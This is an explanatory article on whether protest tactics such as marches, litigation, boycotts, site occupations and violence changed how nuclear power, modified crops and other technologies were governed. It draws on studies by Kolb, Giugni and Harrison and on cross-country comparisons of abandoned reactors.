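# Which protest tactics have changed how contested technologies are governed

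## How can we tell whether a protest changed the rules on a technology?

Protest against a technology is collective action, outside ordinary voting and lobbying, that aims to stop or restrict its use. Since the 1970s its main targets have included nuclear power, genetically modified crops (plants whose DNA scientists have altered), experiments on animals and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Bans or halts followed some of these campaigns, while others drew large crowds without changing the rules. Scholars of social movements have tried to explain the difference for about fifty years, and they still disagree about how much protest matters.

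### Tactics and outcomes

Campaigners' methods fall into six families.

| Tactic | What campaigners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Show decision-makers how many people care, through marches, rallies and petitions | About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982 against the nuclear arms race |
| Litigation | Challenge a project in court or in licensing hearings | Opponents of a reactor ask a judge to annul its construction permit |
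| Market pressure | Press companies rather than governments, through boycotts, retailers, investors or staff refusal | In 1995 drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations over its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation |
| Nonviolent disruption | Stop normal activity without harming people or wrecking property | Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire |
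| Property destruction | Damage crops, machines or buildings without intent to hurt anyone | Activists in Europe wrecked fields of modified crops |
| Violence | Attack people, or credibly threaten to | Someone threatens to kill a scientist who experiments on animals |

Researchers classify protest tactics differently. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, sorts the anti-nuclear movement's methods into signalling, litigation and disruption, and puts sabotage in the same class as site occupations. The research group Social Change Lab found violent tactics less successful than nonviolent ones. But according to *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, a study of the European crop campaigns, its review covered only clear cases of violence, such as physical harm and rioting, so it is weak evidence about tactics like trampling crops.

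Protest outcomes vary as much as tactics do. The weakest is attention, when politicians begin to discuss an issue they had ignored. Walgrave and Vliegenthart measure this effect in *The complex agenda setting power of protest*. A stronger outcome is a decision about one site. In June 1981 the new French government of François Mitterrand cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance had been stubborn, but left the national nuclear programme almost intact. A moratorium, which temporarily halts approvals or construction, has a wider effect. It can be written in law or simply kept up in practice, like the one on new genetically modified crops in Europe from 1999. A statute is harder to reverse. Germany's parliament voted in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Companies can also adopt their own restrictions, as the British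 supermarket chain Iceland did when it dropped genetically modified ingredients in 1998.

Protest can also bring new penalties for protesters or heavier policing. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviews research which found that, after the riots of the 1960s, American cities raised their spending on control and punishment far more than their spending for the rioters' benefit.

Whether a protest appears to have had an effect can depend on which outcome researchers measure. Kolb gives an example from the American civil rights movement in *Protest and Opportunities*. Paul Burstein and Wayne Santoro both asked whether protest helped to bring about laws on equal employment. Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found no influence, while Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence.

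### Three models and four mechanisms

Suppose a government tightens its rules a year after a wave of marches. The marches may have worked directly, on their own. They may have worked indirectly, by winning over voters or politicians who then changed the policy. Or they may have worked only jointly, because the movement already had powerful allies, a sympathetic public, or both. In the joint model, unlike the indirect one, the support doesn't have to come from the protest, but it must be present at the same time.

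Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, tested all three on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995. He counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* and compared each year's count with the next year's change in environmental spending, defence spending, nuclear output and reactor permits. Protest alone was not followed by any change the movements wanted. Its only statistically significant link was with defence budgets, which tended to grow after years of heavy peace protest, plausibly because the same arms build-up drove both. He found no support for the indirect model either. Protest did not shift public opinion, and although peace protests were followed by more pro-peace statements from politicians, those statements had no measurable effect on the defence budget.

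The data supported only the joint model. Federal environmental spending grew faster after years with both many protests and many sympathetic statements by politicians, and nuclear output grew more slowly after years with both protest and public opposition to nuclear power. But this evidence is thin. Each series has 15 to 20 yearly observations and no control variables, and because Giugni left the separate terms out of his regressions, a combined term may reflect the effect of only one of its components. Of the 25 coefficients in his joint tests, five were significant in the direction the movements wanted; at his most lenient threshold, chance would make two or three significant in one direction or the other. Reactors also take years to build, so a one-year lag could hardly capture the effect of protest on nuclear output. The safest conclusion is that protest without allies or public support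 rarely changed national policy in this period, which is a weaker claim than the joint model.

None of this explains how protests change a ministry's decisions. Kolb proposes a set of causal mechanisms, each with its own conditions.

In the disruption mechanism, protest creates a crisis that leaders end by making concessions. The idea comes from Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who argued that even people with little power have some leverage when they withhold a contribution others depend on. A government can ignore the disruption, punish the disruptors or make concessions. In quiet times, the first two options do it little harm. Kolb expects concessions only when the disruption is massive, voters' loyalties are unstable and there is elite conflict, meaning open disagreement about the technology among or within governing parties, officials and business leaders.

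The public preference mechanism works through elections. Every politician has a policy they personally prefer and a policy that would best help them win re-election. Protest can change the second by changing what voters want, usually through media coverage. It can also correct a politician's mistaken idea of what voters already want, which is how signalling works. Policy then changes because politicians adjust before an election or because voters replace them. Public opinion can change without affecting policy if few people care enough about the issue to base their vote on it, or if every major party holds the same position.

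In the judicial mechanism, opponents use courts and licensing procedures to block projects, delay them or raise their cost. Courts are usually weak instruments of social change because they can act only on claims that existing rights cover, rarely stray far from what politicians and the public will accept, and need officials to carry out their orders. Kolb notes that this dependence on officials matters little to opponents of a technology, who want to prevent something rather than bring it about. He still expects litigation to succeed only where elites are divided and political institutions give outsiders many opportunities to intervene.

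Market pressure is a fourth route, which Kolb sets aside because he studies only outcomes that run through the state. Campaigners threaten a company's sales, reputation, finance or workforce, and the company changes course whatever the law requires. This works only when customers can easily buy elsewhere or the company cannot easily replace its employees. Drivers who disliked Shell's plan for the Brent Spar, for example, could easily use another petrol station, and the company gave way within weeks.

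Each mechanism should leave different evidence. If disruption worked, there should be signs of alarm about public order before the concession. If the change came through public preferences, it should follow a shift in the polls or in what politicians believed about public opinion. Litigation leaves rulings and stalled permits, and a boycott should affect sales figures or retailers' contracts before the company changes course. Without such evidence, the claim that protest caused the change is doubtful, even if the dates fit.

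### Why the dates are not enough

The dates often fit several causes. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 followed three years of rising protest against nuclear power, and protest peaked in its aftermath. The American nuclear industry then nearly collapsed, and the demonstrations faded, partly, Giugni suggests, because they had lost their target. It is hard to tell from this sequence whether protesters, the accident or the economics of reactors stopped reactor orders. The cause is clearer in France, where Kolb attributes the small cut in the national nuclear programme to foreseeable overcapacity rather than protest.

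The campaign against modified crops also coincided with unrelated events. Opposition to the crops rose steeply in the same years that mad cow disease became a European scandal (March 1996) and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines (February 1997). Profit was the confounding factor in the case of CFCs, the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of products that contained them, and British aerosol makers dropped their opposition to regulation. But by the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont had also realised that it could earn more from substitutes if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

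The sociologist Charles Tilly used three overlapping circles to represent what a movement demands, what its actions cause, and what outside events cause. A demand can be met through the movement's actions and outside events together, or through outside events alone. Giugni is cautious about crediting protest even in the Brent Spar case, where the boycott and Shell's retreat were only weeks apart, because a politician, for example, might have intervened with Shell in private.

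Scholars also bias the evidence by writing about famous victories. Comparative studies of anti-nuclear movements repeatedly cover France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, where protest was strong, and skip Belgium, Canada, Japan and Luxembourg, where it was weak. Studying only strong movements cannot show whether strength makes a difference. Researchers using broader samples still disagree about which tactics work. William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that those that used violence or disruption won more often. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that tactics had no effect and that groups succeeded when a national crisis arrived.

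### Estimating a world without protest

Every claim that protest worked is a claim about what would have happened without it. In the years Kolb studied, Canada got 12 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and Switzerland got 37 percent. Yet Kolb judges the Swiss movement far more successful than the Canadian one, because it stopped much more of what the industry had planned to build.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, defines the influence of protest as the probability that an outcome occurs with protests minus the probability that it occurs without them. For Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, he estimates that influence at 30 to 50 percentage points, but he does not publish the two probabilities behind that range.

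Suppose Europe in the late 1990s had the food scare but no campaign against modified crops, and the public still had a 60 percent chance of turning against the crops. Suppose also that governments would block approvals half the time if the public turned and one time in ten if it did not. The probability of a halt would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the campaign raised the chance of a public turn to 85 percent, and the chance of governments blocking approvals to 85 percent with a turn and 20 percent without one, the probability of a halt would be 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.2, or about 0.75. Under these assumptions, the campaign raised the probability of a halt by 41 percentage points, which is in the middle of Harrison's range.

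If mad cow disease had a larger effect, the public might turn 80 percent of the time without protest, and governments might then act 70 percent of the time. The probability of a halt without a campaign would rise to 58 percent, and the influence of protest would fall to 17 points. Changing two guesses, both within reason, removes more than half of the effect. Evidence from other countries helps a little. O'Brien writes that the British mad cow scandal also damaged trust in the state in New Zealand, where opponents pressed to make a moratorium on modified organisms permanent. They failed even with both a scare and a campaign, which is a reason to keep the probability of a halt with protests well below 100 percent.

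Harrison first defined protest's effect as 100 percent minus the probability of the outcome without protests, as if the campaigns had made each outcome certain. With the first set of invented numbers, this would credit protest with 66 percentage points instead of 41. Harrison changed the formula after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain to happen.

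His estimates for all his cases are as follows.

| Outcome | Influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on cooling the Earth with reflective particles | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment related to SCoPEx | 10–30 |
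| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of a nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

The ranking is easier to defend than the figures. SCoPEx scores higher than SPICE because its organisers put a test flight on hold only weeks after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, demanded its cancellation. SPICE has a rival explanation, because its lead scientist said it stopped over a conflict of interest involving a patent. But Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in protests over AI. The crop estimate is better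 supported, since his longer study drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. He calls the ranges confidence intervals, but they express his own judgement and are not calculated from a sample. Because he looked for technologies that societies had restrained, the table cannot show how often protest fails.

Harrison's comparison also doesn't separate the effects of different tactics. He counts open letters and public advocacy as protest along with street demonstrations, and his baseline is a world with none of them. To learn what crop destruction added in Europe, he would need a baseline with the same marches, supermarket campaigns and food scare, but no crop destruction.

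## Why did some countries drop nuclear power while others built it despite protest?

France and West Germany had the strongest movements against nuclear power in Western Europe in the 1970s and early 1980s. France still built its reactors more or less as planned, while West Germany gave up about a third of its programme. Denmark and Ireland had smaller movements but never built a reactor. Kolb tried to explain these differences by comparing 18 industrialised democracies from 1973 until the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Most earlier comparisons covered four countries or fewer.

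### Counting reactors that nobody built

To measure what protest prevented, Kolb needed to know how much nuclear capacity each country had planned to build. Wolfgang Rüdig had earlier used a forecast from around the time of the 1973 oil crisis. But many governments enlarged their programmes after the crisis, so Belgium built 324 percent more capacity than that forecast and France 150 percent more. Later forecasts were flawed because they already allowed for the movement's success. Switzerland, for example, built 48 percent less than the early forecast but 19 percent more than one from 1977.

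Kolb therefore went through a nuclear industry magazine and yearbook and counted reactors. For each country he counted the commercial reactors that ran, including any that later closed for purely technical or economic reasons. He then counted the reactors that the industry had planned before Chernobyl but never completed, and those that it had to abandon during construction or operation. Nuclear programme deviation expresses these prevented reactors as a share of all the reactors the country intended to have:

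deviation (%) = 100 × prevented reactors ÷ (reactors built + prevented reactors)

His appendix gives only the percentages, but his account of the Netherlands has enough detail to reconstruct one. Two Dutch reactors were running by 1973, and the government planned three more but gave them up in 1981. Three of the five is 60 percent, which matches his figure.

The measure has two weaknesses. It ignores the size of a programme, so a country that planned a single reactor and dropped it scores 100, while the United States scores 40 despite abandoning dozens. Kolb also excludes economic causes for reactors that had already run but describes no such filter for reactors that utilities cancelled before completion, so an order dropped for lack of demand could count as prevented. The percentages measure how far each programme fell short, but explaining why requires case histories.

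The table compares the results with four conditions that might explain them. Movement strength runs from 0 to 8 and combines mass mobilisation with local resistance. Elite conflict runs from 0 (cross-party consensus for nuclear power) to 3 (at least one major party opposed nuclear power or new plants). Net opposition is the percentage of people against nuclear power minus the percentage in favour, mostly in polls from 1978 to 1984. Openness is a score out of 12 for features that give outsiders access to political decisions, such as federalism, referendums and strong courts.

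| Country | Movement strength | Elite conflict | Net opposition (points) | Openness | Deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| Denmark | 5 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| Ireland | 5 | 3 | 24 | 1 | 100 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Norway | 5 | 2 | 72 | 2 | 100 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 60 |
| Switzerland | 7 | 2 | −1 | 10 | 44 |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 40 |
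| Spain | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 39 |
| West Germany | 8 | 2 | −4 | 8 | 34 |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | −4 | 7 | 25 |
| Finland | 2 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 20 |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Belgium | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Britain | 2 | 1 | −13 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| France | 8 | 0 | −14 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | −27 | 3 | 0 |

### Elite conflict, public opinion and movement strength

Kolb tested eight explanations with Kendall's tau-b, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. It compares every pair of countries to see, for example, whether the one with more elite conflict also lost a larger share of its reactors. A value of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. He ran the test on all 18 countries, then again without Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents only had to prevent a first reactor. An asterisk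 marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Explanation | 18 countries | 14 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Elite conflict | 0.63* | 0.59* |
| Movement had to end a programme rather than prevent one | −0.60* | – |
| Larger population | −0.58* | −0.20 |
| Public opposition | 0.57* | 0.43* |
| Movement strength | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Openness of institutions | 0.11 | 0.51* |
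| Dependence on imported energy | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| Shifts in votes between elections | 0.01 | −0.20 |

Elite conflict had the strongest link with the outcome in both tests. Movement strength alone had no significant link, largely because France had the maximum strength but an outcome score of zero, while the Dutch movement was much weaker and achieved far more. Strength may still matter, because with so few countries only a fairly close relationship can pass a significance test, and the two countries with the weakest movements, Belgium and Canada, built everything they intended.

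All four countries where the movement had to prevent a first reactor scored 100. Kolb attributes this to sunk costs, since a government that has spent nothing on reactors loses little by avoiding a fight, while one with a nuclear industry has money and reputations to protect. These four were also small countries with hostile publics and divided parties, so the statistics can't fully isolate the effect of sunk costs. The Netherlands offers a cleaner comparison. In 1981 the government withdrew its plan for three new reactors, but the movement's campaign to close the two existing ones failed that year (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995, *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact*).

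The result for elite conflict is less reliable than its size suggests. Kolb scored elite conflict himself from other scholars' accounts, over the same years in which the reactors were built or dropped. A country gets the top score when a major party rejects new reactors, which is close to the outcome he is trying to explain. Politicians may also have turned against nuclear power because projects were failing. Sweden is the main exception to the pattern, with a top score for elite conflict but a deviation of only 8 percent.

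Kolb also multiplied movement strength by each of the other conditions to test the joint model, in which protest works only alongside outside support. In the smaller sample, strength combined with openness tracked the outcome slightly better than openness alone (0.56 against 0.51). Strength combined with elite conflict tracked it less well than elite conflict alone (0.50 against 0.59), and combining strength with public opinion also weakened the match. He concludes that protest needs open institutions, which it can't change, and works by influencing public opinion and party splits. Such small differences among 14 countries are weak evidence for this. He acknowledges that only data over time could show that protest shifted opinion.

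Kolb's freely available text is a second draft from 2006 and contains inconsistencies, such as putting Spain's net opposition at 19.7 points in one place and 9.7 in another. Kolb's later book uses the same 18 countries and the same outcome measure. Sebastian Haunss's 2009 review of the book confirms that openness had no significant effect across all 18 countries. The book adds qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions that produce an outcome. It identifies the same two routes to success as the draft: a divided elite together with a hostile public, or open institutions. In both cases the movement also had to keep up its mobilisation.

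### Governments that backed down

Denmark is the clearest example of the public preference mechanism. In 1973 one of its two big electricity companies announced plans for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, with government support. A national campaign group, the Organisation for Information about Atomic Power, called for a public debate before any decision. Only two small left-wing parties backed the idea at first, but parliament agreed to postpone the decision and pay for an information campaign. In 1976 the governing Social Democrats still officially favoured nuclear power but hesitated to put the necessary licensing law to a vote. That August the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from opinion polls how strong the opposition was. He declared that Denmark would introduce nuclear power only with broad public support, and the nuclear part of the energy plan stopped. Parliament formally ruled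 it out in the mid-1980s. The order of events fits the mechanism, because Jørgensen saw the polls before he changed course.

The Irish evidence is weaker. The state electricity company planned a reactor at Carnsore Point in County Wexford, but shelved it when demand stagnated after the oil crisis. The Fianna Fáil party revived the plan after it won the 1977 election. About 15,000 people came to an anti-nuclear festival near the site in August 1978, and the government promised a public inquiry but never held one. In May 1980 Fine Gael, the main opposition party, announced that it was no longer committed to nuclear power. The energy minister postponed the reactor that month, and nobody revived it. The timing supports Kolb's emphasis on party splits. But the polls he uses show a majority for nuclear power in 1978 and a majority against it in 1982, two years after the decision. He estimates opinion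 in 1980 by drawing a straight line between them, which gives a net majority of 10 points against. The earlier stagnation in demand could also plausibly explain why the plan never returned.

In the Netherlands, politicians feared a split in government more than a change in public opinion. In 1974 the government proposed three extra reactors, and naming possible sites set off protests in those towns. Members of the governing coalition also opposed the plan, and when a minister threatened to resign, the cabinet postponed its decision until after the 1977 election. The next coalition favoured nuclear power but promised to build nothing until it had resolved certain safety problems. It also agreed to a national debate on energy, which supporters of nuclear power hoped would channel the protest. After the 1981 election, a new coalition withdrew the plan. Dutch opinion was hostile throughout, but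 it had been slowly shifting in favour of nuclear power since 1978, so growing public opposition can't explain the final decision.

A government can also stop reactors after money has been spent on them. In Spain, the Socialists had taken a stricter line against nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They won the election of October 1982 and adopted an energy plan with a moratorium the following year. They halted work on five plants already under construction. In Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, by contrast, politicians who had been willing to build backed down before voters could punish them.

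Austria had finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum by 50.47 to 49.53 percent. The governing Social Democrats had called the vote expecting to win. The conservative People's Party took no official position, but most of its leaders, including its chairman, argued for a No vote. Kolb thinks the anti-nuclear side would very probably have lost without them, and he describes the result as something of an accident. If about one voter in 200 had switched from No to Yes, Austria would have had a working reactor and its score would have fallen far below 100 percent.

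### Open states and closed ones

The best-known explanation for these national differences predates Kolb's work and comes from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, who compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in 1986. He looked at how easily new demands could enter each political system, for instance through parties, parliament or consultation, and how effectively the state could carry out its decisions. He rated Sweden and the United States as open to new demands and France and West Germany as closed. He rated the French and Swedish states as strong at carrying out policy, and the American and West German states as weak because courts, regional governments and private companies could obstruct them.

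Kitschelt argued that open political systems encourage activists to lobby, petition and sue, while closed ones push them towards confrontation. Their success depends on both how open the system is and how well the state can carry out its policies. Sweden's government changed its policy to meet some of the movement's demands. France's government didn't need to, and could build plants despite the opposition. In the United States and West Germany, opponents couldn't replace the national policy with their own, but they could stall it project by project.

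Kolb's openness score combines these two features. It gives West Germany 8 points, mostly for federalism and strong courts, and Sweden only 2, which reverses Kitschelt's view of which country was more open to new demands. The disagreement helps explain Kolb's mixed result. Openness made little difference where no nuclear industry existed yet, since divided parties or worried politicians could decline to start one. It mattered in countries that were already building, where opponents had little hope of persuading the government and had to obstruct its projects instead. This is close to Kitschelt's point about weak states.

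### Courts in West Germany and France

French and West German opponents of nuclear power filed similar numbers of court cases per reactor. West German judges could examine whether a reactor was safe. In 1972 the country's highest administrative court ruled that safety took precedence over economic development and the promotion of nuclear power. In 1976 parliament amended the atomic energy law to allow a licence only if the builder had taken every necessary precaution in the light of current science and technology. The wording was so vague that administrative judges had to decide what it required. France had no atomic energy statute, only regulations and decrees. Judges there could check whether officials had followed the licensing procedure, but not whether the reactor was safe enough.

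West German law also helped opponents because a lawsuit against a construction permit automatically suspended building, unless the licensing authority declared that the public interest required work to continue. In March 1975 a court in Freiburg overruled such a declaration for the planned reactor at Wyhl because it doubted that a pause would cause an electricity shortage. In 1977 courts suspended construction at Brokdorf, Mülheim-Kärlich, Grohnde and Esenshamm. The judges in the Brokdorf case pointed to contradictory statements by politicians and asked how a court could identify the public interest when politicians had not defined it.

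Kolb takes that remark as evidence that litigation succeeds only when the elite is divided. German courts rejected every anti-nuclear suit while the parties agreed on nuclear power, and their rulings began to vary as that consensus broke down. French opponents sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost everywhere. When a lower court sided with them, an appeal court reversed the decision within months. Comparing Germany and France can't separate the effect of law from that of politics, since France had both narrower judicial review and more united parties. But the Freiburg ruling came before the 1976 amendment and the main split in the governing parties, which suggests that the 1972 judgment mattered in its own right.

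Lack of skill or information is a less likely explanation for the French movement's failure. Andrew Tompkins argues in *Better Active than Radioactive!* (2016) that activists in France and West Germany cooperated across the border much more than historians had assumed. The two movements could learn from each other, yet their results differed. These contacts also complicate Kolb's statistics, which treat each country as a separate case.

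Litigation permanently stopped only one West German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly before the courts finally invalidated its construction permit in 1998. Otherwise, litigation caused delays. Suspensions lengthened construction, and approvals took far longer because officials tried to make new permits "court-proof" by considering every objection opponents might raise. Safety rules also became stricter, partly under pressure from the movement. Kolb cites calculations by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff that the new standards doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

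A 1981 estimate in a nuclear industry magazine put the cost of West German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 without the delays from court orders and changed safety requirements. The industry had an interest in blaming its opponents, and the estimate doesn't separate the cost of lawsuits from the cost of safety improvements that regulators might have demanded anyway. Even so, the delays gave companies time to notice that demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and they cancelled plants they would otherwise have finished.

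### Why Chernobyl moved West Germany but not France

The Chernobyl accident is a natural test of these explanations because several countries faced the same event on the same day. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported in one national newspaper in each of West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Protest surged in West Germany and did not change in the Netherlands. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, and France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in turnout.

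The amount of Chernobyl fallout doesn't explain why countries reacted differently. West Germany received more radiation on average than France or the Netherlands, but about as much as Switzerland, where the reaction was milder. Radiation also varied sharply within countries, and some French regions recorded up to 400 times the normal level. In the first weeks, neither governments nor citizens could reliably tell how badly they were affected. At the Rhine crossing between Kehl and Strasbourg, the German authorities kept children off the grass and farmers left their lettuces in the ground, while French officials declared very similar lettuces harmless.

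Politics differed much more between the countries. West German activists were already campaigning against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had rejected the plant in 1984. After the accident, their national congress voted to phase out nuclear power within ten years, and doubts spread even within the governing parties. In France, the anti-nuclear movement had become marginal after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party still supported nuclear power. The Dutch government faced an election within weeks, so it quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors. That left protesters without an obvious target, and the few rallies there drew only dozens of people.

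Koopmans and Duyvendak complicate Kolb's account of public opinion. They argue that movements which had managed to block or slow nuclear expansion were better able to win over the public and bring people onto the streets. If they are right, public hostility and abandoned reactors may be linked partly because people turned against an industry that was already in trouble.

Giugni found even less effect in the United States, where protest alone changed neither nuclear policy nor public opinion. One of his measures, nuclear output, does not account for how many reactors a country had planned, but he also examined reactor permits, which reflect decisions more directly. The evidence that protest attracted media attention is stronger. Kolb cites research that found that West German newspapers began to treat nuclear power as news after the occupation at Wyhl, and that American coverage rose and fell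 with the size of each year's largest demonstration.

### Did costs do the work?

The most serious rival explanation is economic. Utilities had ordered reactors expecting electricity demand to keep growing quickly, but after 1973 it didn't, and costs rose at the same time. Elizabeth Nichols argued in 1987 that American utilities abandoned reactors, even after construction had begun, mainly for economic reasons. James Jasper, who compared nuclear politics in the United States, Sweden and France, also doubted that protest had caused the cuts. American utilities had announced more than 400 reactors by the end of the 1970s, ordered 241 and then cancelled almost half of those.

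Some evidence suggests that the industry's troubles produced the protest. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) traces the American movement to the early 1970s, when changes in financial and energy markets threatened nuclear power and its supporters defended it politically. That defence gave opponents a visible target and a shared sense of injustice. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that anti-nuclear protest increased after an American reactor was cancelled, which they attribute to activists emboldened by victory. Simply comparing the numbers of protests and cancellations would therefore exaggerate what protest achieved.

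Kolb replies that the costs were partly political. Protest and lawsuits lengthened construction, raised safety requirements and made nuclear electricity less competitive, so a utility that cancelled a plant for financial reasons might still have been responding to its opponents. This is plausible, but he gives no estimate of how much of the American cost increase came from protest. The West German case suggests that protest and economic pressure worked together. Most of the plants that courts delayed there eventually opened, so delay alone seldom stopped a project. Slower growth in demand was not decisive on its own either, since French planners foresaw overcapacity and trimmed their programme only slightly.

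Protest could also reduce how much a nuclear utility could earn. American power companies were local monopolies, and a state commission set the rate of return that each could earn on its assets. Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza (2022), in *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, found that commissions set lower returns for utilities after protests against their nuclear plants, although the protesters were campaigning to stop the plants, not to lower returns. The effect was stronger where elected politicians and regulators sympathised with the activists' goals. Commissioners had reason to respond because protests could alert them to a change in local opinion, and governors and legislatures usually controlled their appointments and budgets.

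An early draft of the study, *The Impact of Social Activism on Corporate Nonmarket Performance* (2018), covers 206 utilities and 1,886 rate reviews between 1970 and 1995. It counts protests that the *New York Times* reported near each company's plants. The average permitted return was 9.89 percent, about 0.6 percentage points less than the companies had asked for, a difference of six million dollars a year on a billion dollars of assets. To isolate the effect of protest, Fremeth and colleagues compared each utility with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. They also modelled when companies requested reviews, because companies usually chose the timing.

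This is better evidence than a comparison of 18 national averages, but it doesn't rule out an economic explanation. A plant that runs late and over budget may both attract protesters and make a commission less generous. Fremeth and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for whether a plant was awaiting construction, being built or running, but a project can run into trouble at any of those stages.

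## Did site occupations, clashes and attacks stop nuclear plants?

Lawsuits could delay a reactor, but some opponents tried to stop construction physically. They occupied building sites, fought the police and, in the Basque Country, carried out bombings and killings. Kolb finds that movements in France, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, the United States and West Germany regularly used site occupations or other disruption. The disruption reached the scale of a crisis only in France, West Germany and, to a lesser degree, Switzerland.

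Campaigners mostly used these tactics against governments that had refused to listen. In Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, politicians responded to protest early enough that opponents had little reason to occupy sites. Simply comparing countries with and without disruption would therefore make disruption look less effective than it was. Belgian and Canadian opponents, however, avoided disruption even when their governments ignored them.

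Individual sites make a better comparison.

| Site | Tactic | Turnout | State response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyhl, West Germany | Nonviolent disruption: site occupation for most of 1975 | A few hundred, then several thousand | Police cleared the site once, then the state government negotiated | The company never built the plant |
| Brokdorf, West Germany | Mass protest with violent clashes from late 1976 | About 10,000 at the first large demonstration | Police blocked the site and prevented a lasting occupation | The reactor opened in 1986 |
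| Creys-Malville, France | Mass demonstration that became a violent confrontation, July 1977 | 40,000–60,000 | Police fought demonstrators, and the government kept its policy | The reactor opened in 1986 |
| Seabrook, United States | Disciplined nonviolent disruption from 1976 | About 2,000 in the 1977 occupation | Police arrested more than 1,400 people | The company finished one reactor and abandoned another |
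| Lemóniz, Spain | Mass marches, alongside property destruction and killings by the armed group ETA | 150,000–200,000 at the largest march, in 1977 | Governments backed the plant until late 1982 | Spain abandoned two nearly finished reactors |

Neither turnout nor nonviolence reliably predicted whether a plant would be stopped. The protest at Creys-Malville drew far more people than the one at Wyhl, but the reactor there was still built. Protesters occupied both Wyhl and Seabrook nonviolently, but only the Wyhl plant was stopped.

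### Occupations at Wyhl and Seabrook

In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the building site at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Police removed them, but within days several thousand came back and stayed until the contractor, the state government and the protesters informally agreed on a moratorium. The occupation led the state government to negotiate, but the Freiburg court also ruled against immediate construction that March, while protesters held the site. The occupation and the ruling reinforced each other, and because they overlapped, it is unclear whether either would have been enough on its own.

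Wyhl did not become a national crisis. Kolb notes that every party kept nuclear power out of the autumn 1976 federal election campaign, and that voters did not rank it high among their concerns. The parties had already seen that the issue divided their own supporters, so they had a reason to avoid it.

At Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, the Clamshell Alliance trained its members in nonviolence before they entered the site. The protests began in 1976 but did not prevent construction, which ended in 1986. Their main influence was on other movements. According to *Local activism can't be crushed, research finds. At most, it changes target* (2020), Bocconi University's summary of the study by Piazza and Perretti, Seabrook gave activists across the country a model for organising large-scale direct action. The AIDS campaign group ACT UP was among those that adopted it. The company building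 the plant abandoned the second of its two planned reactors, but protest is only one possible reason, because the company's finances were failing and it went bankrupt in 1988.

Nonviolence was not enough to stop a plant. Seabrook's opponents avoided the violence that divided the French and German movements, but the company and its regulators could still go ahead with construction after the arrests.

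### How clashes at Brokdorf led to a licensing pause

Unlike Wyhl, Brokdorf caused a crisis. A few weeks after the 1976 election, the authorities issued a construction permit for a reactor there, near the mouth of the Elbe, but announced it only after the company had moved in equipment overnight and police had closed off the site. Two weeks later about 10,000 angry demonstrators arrived, and large groups broke through the police barriers. Kolb likens the fighting that followed to civil war. The police kept the demonstrators from occupying the site permanently.

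Nuclear power then went to the top of the national news and the political agenda. State branches of the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, who governed together in Bonn, began to take anti-nuclear positions. Protests of similar size followed at Brokdorf and other sites, often with more fighting. The movement's proposal for a moratorium on new plants won considerable support in both governing parties.

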